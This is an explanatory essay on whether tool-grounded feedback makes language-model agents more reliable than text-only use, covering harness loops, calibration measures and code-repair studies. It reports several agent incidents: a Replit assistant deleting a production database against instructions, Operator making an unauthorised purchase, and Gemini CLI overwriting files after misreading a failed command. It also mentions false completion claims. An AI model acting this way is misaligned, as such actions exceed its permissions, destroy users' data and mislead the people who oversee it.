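# Whether Tool-Grounded Feedback Makes AI Models More Reliable Than Text-Only Use

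## Text-only models, tool-using agents and the meaning of reliability

Tool-grounded feedback is information that an AI model receives from software that runs outside the model, such as a compiler error, a test result or a list of the files in a folder. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, a large language model only takes in text and generates more text, in small units called tokens. It can write a computer program but cannot run it unless developers connect the model to tools that run programs and return the results.

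Whether this connection makes models more reliable matters to anyone who gives work to a model and has to decide how much of the result to check. One appealing idea is that a model that repeatedly encounters concrete errors will estimate its own chances of success better than a model that only produces text. Testing this idea requires being clear about how the two uses differ and what "reliable" means.

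### One task in two settings

Suppose a user keeps a list of orders in a file named sales.csv and asks for a Python program that prints the total sales for each month. In text-only deployment the model can only read and write text, and nothing it writes runs before the user sees it. The model receives the request, along with some general instructions from the service, and writes something like this:

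```
import csv
totals = {}
with open("sales.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        month = row["date"][:7]
        totals[month] = totals.get(month, 0) + float(row["amount"])
for month, total in sorted(totals.items()):
    print(month, total)
```

The program is sensible, and it fails. The model guessed that the file has a column named "date", and in this file the column is "order_date". Many current models generate pages of reasoning before they answer, but reasoning is more text, and no amount of it would reveal a name that exists only on the user's disk. So the model stops, and the user finds the error. (A user who pastes the error back into the chat is doing by hand what an agent's software does automatically.)

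Anthropic states in its developer documentation that, without tools, Claude can only respond with text. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Nathan Lambert distinguishes questions that a single search can answer, such as who the president is today, from jobs that a model cannot attempt alone, such as moving files between folders. The sales program falls somewhere between the two, because a model without tools can attempt it and may get it right by luck.

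The same model becomes an agent when it has a few tools. The programmer Simon Willison's working definition, in *What is agentic engineering?*, is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Software called a harness runs the model's tool calls. The model generates a request in a fixed format, and the harness recognises the request, carries it out and appends the result to the text that the model receives next. The model never accesses the file system directly. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that models are also stateless, which means they retain nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole history every time. The text that a model receives in each call is its context.

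Some of that text is there before the model generates anything. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex supplies: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the current folder and type of command line, and then the user's request. The sales task might then go as follows.

| Model call | The model generates | The harness | New text in the context |
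|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to create totals.py, with the program above | Writes the file | The request, the program and a confirmation |
| 2 | A request to run totals.py | Runs it until Python stops | The command and an error: line 5, KeyError: 'date' |
| 3 | A request to print the first line of sales.csv | Reads the file | The request and the line "order_date,amount" |
| 4 | A request to change "date" to "order_date" in line 5 | Edits the file | The edit and a confirmation |
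| 5 | A request to run totals.py again | Runs it to the end | The command and twelve monthly totals |
| 6 | A message to the user, with no tool request | Ends the loop | The message |

The error message gave the location of the fault and the missing key, but the model still had to get the right column name from the file. By the sixth call, the context held the faulty program, the error, the header line and the correction, none of which the text-only model received. The second run finished without an error, but that doesn't show the totals are correct. If the file listed some orders twice, the totals would be too high, yet Python would raise no error and the closing message would be the same.

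### What differs besides the feedback

The error message may not fully explain why the agent ended with a program that runs and the text-only model did not. The agent also had two attempts, because it ran two versions of its program, and extra attempts help even if nobody reads the errors. If a model solves a task on 40% of independent tries, and a test can detect a success, then at least one of three tries will succeed 78% of the time.

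The agent also used more computation, making six model calls instead of one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects, and compared their token use with that of two kinds of coding work without tools. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as single-round reasoning about code and about 1,200 times as many as a coding conversation over several rounds. These ratios overstate how much tool use itself adds, because repairing a fault in a large project is a bigger job than either of the other two. Most of the tokens were input, because the harness keeps resending a growing history. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. When an agent worked on the same problem four times, accuracy rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the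 next, then levelled off. Runs that used more tokens included more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

A long history can itself change the outcome. Each model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens it accepts per call. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the session. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. With a deliberately small window of 20,480 tokens, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

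The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, also differs. Willison reports that in coding agents it can run to hundreds of lines. An agent may test its work partly because of these instructions, and a text-only model might also behave differently with equally detailed instructions.

It is unclear how much the engineering around a model matters. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three production harnesses that differ in system prompt, tools and handling of context. On 45 hard tasks, swapping one harness for another changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. But one harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led one of them by 14 points with another. All three harnesses offered tools, so the result is not direct evidence on how agents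 compare with text-only models. It does mean that chance can easily be mistaken for an effect when a study runs each setting only once.

Mistakes can have more immediate consequences when a model uses tools, because it can run commands itself instead of leaving a person to run the code it writes. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from 2025. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions against such changes, and OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 when asked to find cheap eggs. Small mistakes can also compound over a long run, a risk that Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists alongside higher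 cost.

A comparison that reports only how many tasks each setting solved mixes all of these influences with the effect of the feedback.

### Kinds of feedback

Different tools give different kinds of feedback. A compiler translates a program and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language before anything runs. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) points out that how much it catches depends on the language, since Java checks types at this stage while Python detects many errors only at run time. No compiler would have caught the wrong column name in the sales program, because the correct name is in the data file, not the code. A test runs the program and compares the result with an expected one, so a test that contains the correct total for March could expose the duplicate orders. The file system returns what is stored on the machine,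 such as the header line in the third call. A search engine returns documents that may be out of date, irrelevant or false.

Feedback also varies in content, and the same source can provide very different amounts of information. A test can return as little as pass or fail. A score also shows how much is correct, for example that nine of the twelve months are right. A located error message gives the line, the type of fault and perhaps the expected value. Lalonde and colleagues took 50 Java tasks from an existing benchmark whose checks returned only pass or fail. They judged this too little to guide a repair, so they had a language model convert the checks to JUnit, a testing framework that can report where a test failed and which chain of function calls led there. They then inspected all 50 conversions by hand.

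*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for code repair, pairs each faulty program with several alternative feedback messages. One comes from a tool that analyses code without running it, and another lists failing tests and expected outputs. A third is a fixed sentence that says the code is wrong and asks for a fix, without diagnosing the error. The set also includes reviews by another language model, one written with access to the correct solution and one without. Such a review can be useful, but it does not count as tool-grounded feedback if no code or tool was run to produce it.

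*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into two broad kinds. Verification tools, such as code interpreters and calculators, check or compute by execution. Evidence tools, such as web search, retrieve material that may be wrong or irrelevant. A verification tool's output is dependable only as an answer to the question put to it, so if a model enters the wrong column of figures into a calculator, it will get the exact sum of that column.

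### Reliability and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a model gets right. Reliability also depends on how the model's successes and failures are patterned, which an average doesn't show. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency means that the same task under the same conditions gives the same result. Two agents can both average 80% accuracy on 100 tasks and still differ in consistency. A steady agent solves the same 80 tasks on every run and always fails the other 20, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. Over five runs, the steady agent solves 80 tasks all five times, and the erratic agent about 33. The pass^k score measures this consistency because, as Lambert explains, it requires success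 on all k trials. The more familiar pass@k requires only one success in k trials, so it ranks the erratic agent higher, since that agent will solve practically every task at least once in five runs. The steady agent is more useful to most users because they can learn which 20 tasks to do themselves.

Robustness is the ability to tolerate disturbances. A robust agent still produces the monthly totals when the user rewords the request, the file's columns are in a different order, or a tool times out and has to run again. Text-only use has no tool failures, so connecting a model to tools for feedback also adds new ways for it to fail.

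Safety, in this narrow sense, means limiting the harm that failures cause. A program that lists totals in the wrong order is a nuisance, but one that overwrites sales.csv while adding it up destroys the user's records. Each counts as one failed task in an accuracy score. Predictability is whether a model's confidence helps users anticipate its failures.

None of this makes accuracy dispensable. An agent that fails every task in the same way is perfectly consistent.

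### Measuring confidence

Predictability has two components that are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so a well-calibrated model should solve about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Researchers can derive a confidence figure from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers or from the agreement among repeated answers, or they can ask the model for a number. With agents, they commonly ask after the run is over.

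If a model gives 70% confidence on each of 100 tasks and solves 70 of them, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores can't help a user identify which 30 results to redo, because they are the same for every task.

Three measures make the point exact. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups tasks into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of tasks solved, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks in each bin:

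ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |share solved in bin − average confidence in bin|

The 100 tasks here all fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, the ideal value. The ECE depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the boundaries between bins.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

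Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. With a forecast of 0.7 for every task, each of the 70 successes contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and each of the 30 failures contributes 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) counts a tie as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example, all 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives ties no credit and, taken literally, would return 0. This difference matters because a model that states its confidence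 in a few round numbers will produce many ties.

The next table sets that model beside two other imaginary ones. Each solves 70 of 100 tasks.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 tasks (54 solved) and 40% on 40 tasks (16 solved) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 95% on the 70 solved tasks and 85% on the 30 failed tasks | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

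The model that states 95% and 85% is badly overconfident, and its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the model with no discrimination. Yet it is the most useful of the three models to anyone who has learned to accept its answers at 95% and redo those at 85%. No single measure would have shown this. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how to train models to state their confidence, reports all three measures together for a similar reason.

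Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. A developer with enough past results can relabel a model's confidence scores, so that "85%" becomes something close to zero. If the relabelling keeps the scores in the same order, AUROC does not change. Grimbly applied such a correction to models that answered multiple-choice questions in African languages. Calibration error fell, but the share of questions that a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate did not rise.

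*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of factual questions wrongly and whose confidence separates correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to discard 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the upper end of what the paper found in the literature for factual questions, the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The paper's argument concerns models that answer from memory. An agent can, at least in principle, also base its confidence on the errors and test results from its own run, because they are in its context when it states that confidence.

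## Three views on whether tools make models reliable

People who build and study agents hold three views on whether tools make models reliable. Some argue that running a program supplies facts that text cannot. Others argue that feedback improves only what it measures. A third group warns that acting on real systems brings failures that chat does not have. These views are partly compatible. Simon Willison argues both for execution and against relying on it in the same blog post, and all three arguments appear in Anthropic's advice to developers.

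### Execution supplies facts that text cannot

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that programmers worry about the wrong thing when a language model hallucinates, or invents, a function or even a whole software library. Programmers often complain about these hallucinations, and some stop trusting the model after seeing one. But an invented function causes an error as soon as anyone runs the program, and the programmer or the agent can then fix it. With code, Willison writes, "you get a powerful form of fact checking for free". Readers need a critical eye and some skill at checking facts to find an invented fact in an essay, because it causes no error.

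This argument is about the information the model has, and it holds however capable the model is. The model may have learned from code for many versions of a library, and the request may not mention which one the user has, so the model may be unable to tell whether a function exists in that version. Running the code once settles the question, as it did with the wrong column name in the sales program. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison even calls the ability to execute its own code the defining characteristic of a coding agent.

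Anthropic extends the argument beyond code. In *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang write that agents need "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call, to assess their progress. Checking at each step matters because an agent can fix a fault found at step three with one correction, while the same fault found at step forty may have spoiled everything built on it. An agent that can judge its progress should also be better able to judge its chance of success.

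A later guide, Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025), makes the boldest version of this claim. It describes agents that can check and improve their own output as "fundamentally more reliable" because they catch mistakes before the mistakes compound. It says the best feedback comes from applying explicit rules and explaining which ones failed and why. It therefore recommends that a model write TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared data types, and run a linter, a program that searches code for likely faults. For an agent that drafts emails, code could reject invalid addresses and warn if the user has never written to the recipient before. The guide also discusses using a second language model to judge the output, but describes this method as generally not very robust.

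David Silver and Richard Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they make the more ambitious argument that a model trained to imitate human thought inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the best thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the best thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Silver and Sutton expect that even a sophisticated agent without such contact with the world will become an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

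They distinguish between judging an action in advance and measuring its consequences, and human feedback can do either. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted gives what they call a grounded reward. Their main example of learning from consequences is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had created over many years, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

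Most of Silver and Sutton's essay is about training, which limits what it can show about tools in use. Feedback during training changes the model itself, and the change remains if a developer later removes the tools. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include an agent that adapts within a single task, using only what is in its context. But someone could accept their whole argument about training and still doubt that a compiler error helps a model much during the task where it occurs.

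### Feedback improves only what it measures

Willison devotes the other half of his 2025 post to mistakes more dangerous than invented functions. The real risk, he writes, is mistakes that the compiler or interpreter does not catch at once, "and these happen all the time!" (An interpreter runs code directly, as Python does.) The duplicate orders in the sales file are an example. Model-written code also tends to look excellent, with sensible names and convincing comments, which can make a reviewer trust it too easily. Willison does not think even comprehensive automated tests prove that a program does the right thing. In *Agentic manual testing*, he mentions software that passes every test and then crashes the server on startup or fails to display a crucial part of the screen.

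Willison responds to the gaps in feedback by having agents run more than the tests. They also try out the finished software as a user would, by sending it requests or operating it in a browser, and he finds that this often reveals problems the tests missed.

In *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly* (2025), published a week later, the programmer Chris Krycho accepts Willison's premises but draws a more pessimistic conclusion and defends the programmers whose confidence crashed. Whether a function exists is "statically knowable", meaning that one can find out without running the program. Krycho argues that a model that gets something this basic wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. Krycho leaves open whether experienced programmers can use these models productively, but holds that they can only if they expect errors of every kind in everything the models produce.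 On this argument, even after an agent meets five errors and repairs them, those errors are a reason to suspect a sixth that went undetected.

The disagreement depends on whether visible and hidden mistakes have the same causes. Willison treats hallucinations as separate from bugs, and advises reducing them by choosing well-established libraries or pasting example code into the context. That advice makes sense if a model invents functions mainly because it has seen too little of a library, in which case its logic may be sound. Krycho rejects the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong than when it is right. If the same process produces visible and hidden mistakes, a visible mistake is evidence of hidden ones.

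Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) apply a similar worry to whole tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they worry that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, and that progress on these may be weak evidence of progress on open-ended ones.

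*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) supports their claim with a study by Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave each question to a frontier agent with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. An AI reviewing tool had already raised many of the problems that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

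No tool rejects an unpromising research direction the way a compiler rejects faulty code. That is the most natural interpretation of the result in favour of Kapoor and colleagues, though two papers are a small sample and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The study also had no text-only comparison, so it can show that access to tools was not enough for open-ended research, but not that the tools failed to help. The idea of a chasm is also compatible with Willison's case for execution, since feedback could widen the gap by making agents far more reliable on checkable work.

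Anthropic accepts part of this argument. *Building effective agents* attributes the success of coding agents partly to automated tests that can verify their solutions, but calls human review "crucial" for ensuring that a solution fits the wider requirements of a system. An agent that writes its own tests can also build the same misreading of the request into both the program and the tests, and everything will pass. One precaution, described in Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, is to have a separate session of the model, with a fresh context, make the final check, so that the assumptions behind the code do not influence the verdict. A fresh session can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way, because it is the same model.

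### Acting brings failures that chat does not have

Because an agent runs its own commands, a mistake can do lasting damage before anyone sees it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a July 2025 report from Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if the folder existed and issued commands to move the files there. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before it. According to Gupta's report, all but one of the files were overwritten, and attempts to restore them failed.

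The agent did have tool-grounded feedback, but it misread the failure of its first command as a success and based every later step on that mistake. A text-only model could have suggested the same commands, but the user would then have entered them one at a time and could have noticed the first failure before any file moved. In *Remediation*, Jack Vanlightly points out that the agents in this incident and a similar one caused the damage and then failed to repair it. He concludes that developers need to plan for recovery when they design an agent, rather than leave it to the agent.

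Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also mainly concerned that no person stands between the model's output and its effects. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Bengio says that in a chat "the human is in the loop", while agents can work on a problem for hours or days, so users would need much greater reliability before they could trust an agent with their passwords. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's 2026 edition makes the similar point that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

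Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act over long periods, but they argue that experience also helps agents correct themselves. An agent can detect broken hardware and work around it, or observe that its behaviour is causing distress and change it, whereas a fixed system may not detect that anything has changed. They add that people can also correct a badly chosen reward over time by trial and error, though with no guarantee that this will work perfectly. Their argument is weaker for mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a user's file, because the agent may behave better next time but the user has still lost the file.

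How often such failures occur depends partly on the tools. Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location from the current folder, after it had moved to a different folder. The mistakes stopped when they changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which give the full location. Backups and restricted test environments, known as sandboxes, can similarly keep a mistake from causing permanent loss. The warning about action therefore applies most to agents with broad access and few safeguards. Even these agents could complete more tasks than a text-only model while doing more harm when they fail.

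### The arithmetic of slips and repairs

A simple calculation shows how errors accumulate over a long task and how much feedback might help. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and that a single slip ruins the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all 70 steps succeed about 49% of the time (0.99⁷⁰). In ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warns that a 1% error rate compounds over 50 to 100 steps until the outcome is potentially "50/50". The same formula gives 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. He was talking about plans made with a world model, a simulation that an AI system uses to predict what will happen.

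Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For *s* = 0.5, *H* is about 69 steps when the per-step accuracy *p* is 0.99 and about 693 when *p* is 0.999. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, because an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the model useful on tasks ten times as long.

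Feedback can produce the same kind of improvement. If an agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its slips before they do harm, only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps leave a lasting fault:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If the agent slips on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of those slips, the rate of lasting faults falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing 70 steps rises to about 87%. The table also shows two less favourable cases, one where the agent repairs only 30% of its slips, and one where it repairs 80% but makes twice as many because it acts through tools.

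| Slips per step | Share repaired | Lasting faults per step | Chance that 70 steps succeed | Steps at which the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% | 49% | 69 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 87% | 347 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 61% | 99 |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 76% | 173 |

If 80% of slips are repaired, tools would have to increase slips fivefold, to 5% per step, before they cancelled the benefit. This favours the case for execution, provided that repair is that common and that slips are equally harmful with and without tools.

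The same numbers also support the worry about hidden mistakes. Suppose the agent repairs every slip that raises an error, and the other 20% of slips raise none. About 13% of tasks then contain at least one hidden slip, with or without tools. In the text-only setting, 51% of tasks fail, and many of those failures become obvious when the user runs the program. With the agent, only 13% fail, but all of these are silent failures, wrong results that look like successes because they raise no error.

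Each side disputes different assumptions behind these figures. Willison and Anthropic reject the idea that one mistake must ruin a task, since an agent's loop is meant to recover from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues assume this only to illustrate the mathematics, and they credit a similar simplification to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Krycho and Kapoor's group would question the 80%, because the mistakes that software can detect are not a random sample of all mistakes. A misunderstood request is hard to detect and may affect every later step. Vanlightly's cases cast doubt on repair, because an agent cannot undo some actions even if it notices the mistake immediately.

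There is no good reason to believe that steps are fully independent. Sinha and colleagues found that past errors in the context made further errors more likely in models that answered directly, but not in models that reasoned before answering. This effect doesn't change the 49%, because a task with no repair fails at the first error. It would lower the 87%, because the agent keeps working after an error with the mistake still in its context.

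Longer tasks provide some evidence about how well agents recover from mistakes, but it does not settle the question. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on agents attempting 170 tasks of varying length. A constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task fitted the data fairly well. On that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person one day has a 25% chance of finishing one that takes two days. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

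In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate of failure in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced Ord that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. At the typical rate of decline Hamilton estimated for agents, a 50% chance of success at one task length becomes about 35% at twice that length, compared with 25% under a constant rate. At the rate estimated for people, it becomes about 41%. Better recovery could explain the decline, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks, since failures on hard tasks tend to come early. All the AI systems in this data were agents, so the curves cannot show how text-only models would have done.

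Differences in task difficulty also affect how confident an agent should be. If every step of every task carried the same independent risk, the number of visible errors in a run would be almost useless for predicting hidden slips, and Krycho's inference would fail. Suppose instead that half of all 70-step tasks are easy, with slips on 0.2% of steps, and half are hard, with slips on 1.8%, and that 80% of slips are visible in both. Runs with at least one visible error then contain a hidden slip about 19% of the time, and runs without one about 8% of the time. An agent could therefore use its repaired errors to state lower confidence where warranted, but not if it looked only at the final clean run.

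### Where the views part

Experiments can test six points on which these arguments depend.

1. Whether execution feedback helps more than another attempt. Models struggle to correct themselves unaided, which is consistent with the claim that execution supplies missing facts. But an agent's extra tries might account for much of its advantage.
2. Whether models make use of the error messages they receive. Willison and Anthropic expect an agent to diagnose and repair what a message reports. The Gemini CLI case is one in which the agent continued as if a failed command had worked.
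3. Whether passing the tests means that the task is done. The more often work that passes is still wrong, the stronger the case that feedback improves only what it measures.
4. Whether seeing failures makes confidence more accurate. Errors in a run could reveal that a task is hard, or a passed test could make an agent confident about requirements that the test never covered.
5. Whether agents' words match what they did. False claims of completion would deprive users of the facts that execution had supplied, and would make it harder for them to step in before damage spreads.
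6. Whether the benefit lies in the tools or in the training. Silver and Sutton's argument suggests that a model could learn from consequences during training and keep some of the benefit when it later works in text alone.

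## Does execution feedback help more than another attempt?

Models produce many more working programs when a harness checks their code and returns the error messages. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the messages, because the model with the harness usually gets several attempts in these comparisons and the text-only model gets one.

A tool can improve results by showing which of several attempts works, or by supplying a fact that the model uses in its next attempt. A user could get the first benefit by asking a text-only model for five programs and keeping one that runs, but the second requires the model to use the error message.

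### Revising an answer with nothing new to go on

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without outside help, although several research groups reported that year that such reviews could improve a model's answers. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on maths, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common-sense knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

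The earlier papers had found gains partly because the researchers used an answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. The key kept the model from changing correct answers and gave it another chance at every wrong one, but someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model.

Some of the other gains came from the wording of the prompts. In one constrained writing task, the review prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

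They also argued that a method that uses several responses should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number. Their example was multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the maths problems with a single response and 83.0% when three copies debated for two rounds, which took nine responses. But it solved 88.2% when it answered each problem nine times independently and the most common answer was chosen. Revising an old attempt without new information, by contrast, made the results worse.

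*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research published up to May 2024. It found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its answers on general tasks, but self-correction worked well when the model received reliable external feedback. Examples include Self-Debug, which gives a model feedback from a code interpreter, and CRITIC, which uses an interpreter and web search. CRITIC's developers also tested it without the tools, and the survey counts that result as a failure of self-correction. The model could revise its answer in both versions, so the chance to revise does not explain the difference.

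The survey did not settle whether feedback beats other uses of the same computation, because many papers lacked strong baselines. It also said that a fair test needs a first answer as good as the available information allows. Tests with an interpreter usually meet this condition, because the interpreter has nothing to run until the model has written some code. Tests with a search engine often do not, because the model could have searched before answering, and allowing searches only during revision makes the first answer worse than it could have been.

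Models have changed since these experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they respond. Kamoi and colleagues had already found that large-scale additional training can make self-correction work. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, past errors did not lead reasoning models to make more. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can check a chain of logic, but they remain relevant when the missing fact lies outside the text, as with the column name in the sales file.

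### Sixteen models and a C compiler

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) studied the effect of a single tool, the compiler gcc. Sixteen models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), wrote C programs for 699 tasks from RosettaCode, a public collection of programming problems. In text-only use, each model had one attempt per task. In agent use, if a program did not compile, the harness sent the model the program and the error message, and the model tried again, for up to five rounds in all.

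Every model produced more programs that compiled when it had gcc. The gains ranged from 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, with a median of 13.5. Of the programs that failed in the first round but compiled later, two-thirds compiled in the second round, when the model had received only one error message.

Blind retries could have produced much of this. Suppose that a model makes five independent attempts at each task and that the compiler only sorts the programs that compile from those that do not. If each attempt compiles with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of the five compiles is

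P(at least one compiles) = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

This formula gives an upper bound because real tasks differ in difficulty, and extra attempts add little on very easy or nearly impossible ones. The table applies the formula to five of the models.

| Model | Compiled with one attempt | Compiled with gcc, up to five rounds | Ceiling for five blind attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 92.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
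| Code Llama, 7 billion | 48.2% | 78.8% | 96% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% | 86% |
| SmolLM 2, 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% | 14% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% | 63% |

Fifteen of the 16 models finished below their ceilings for blind retries, so the gains alone cannot show that the error messages helped. Blind retries may still have done worse, because their true results could be far below the ceilings.

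The exception is the smaller Qwen 3 model, and its gain probably has more to do with the format of its answers than with programming. The study's software looked for code between special markers and, if it found none, treated the whole answer as code, so any stray prose would stop the program from compiling. The first prompt asked for code with no description. The follow-up prompt also asked the model to put the code in a marked block, so it added an instruction, as the second prompt did in Huang and colleagues' writing task. Qwen's second answers had almost no text in common with its first ones and differed from them by 338 lines on average, so the model does not seem to have been fixing small syntax errors.

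The types of error that fell most are better evidence that the messages mattered. On the tasks where the agents gained most, failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Calls to missing functions, including programs without the main function that C requires, fell by 87%, and syntax errors by 75%. Answers in the wrong programming language fell by only 44%, and answers with missing code markers by 36%. Kjellberg and colleagues note that the messages for the first two types named the faulty line or the missing function, while the messages for the last two were ambiguous. The clarity of a message could not affect retries made without seeing it, although such retries might also remove careless slips more easily than fixed habits. Most models also made small edits between rounds instead of starting again. Llama 3.3, for example, changed about eight lines between its first and second versions.

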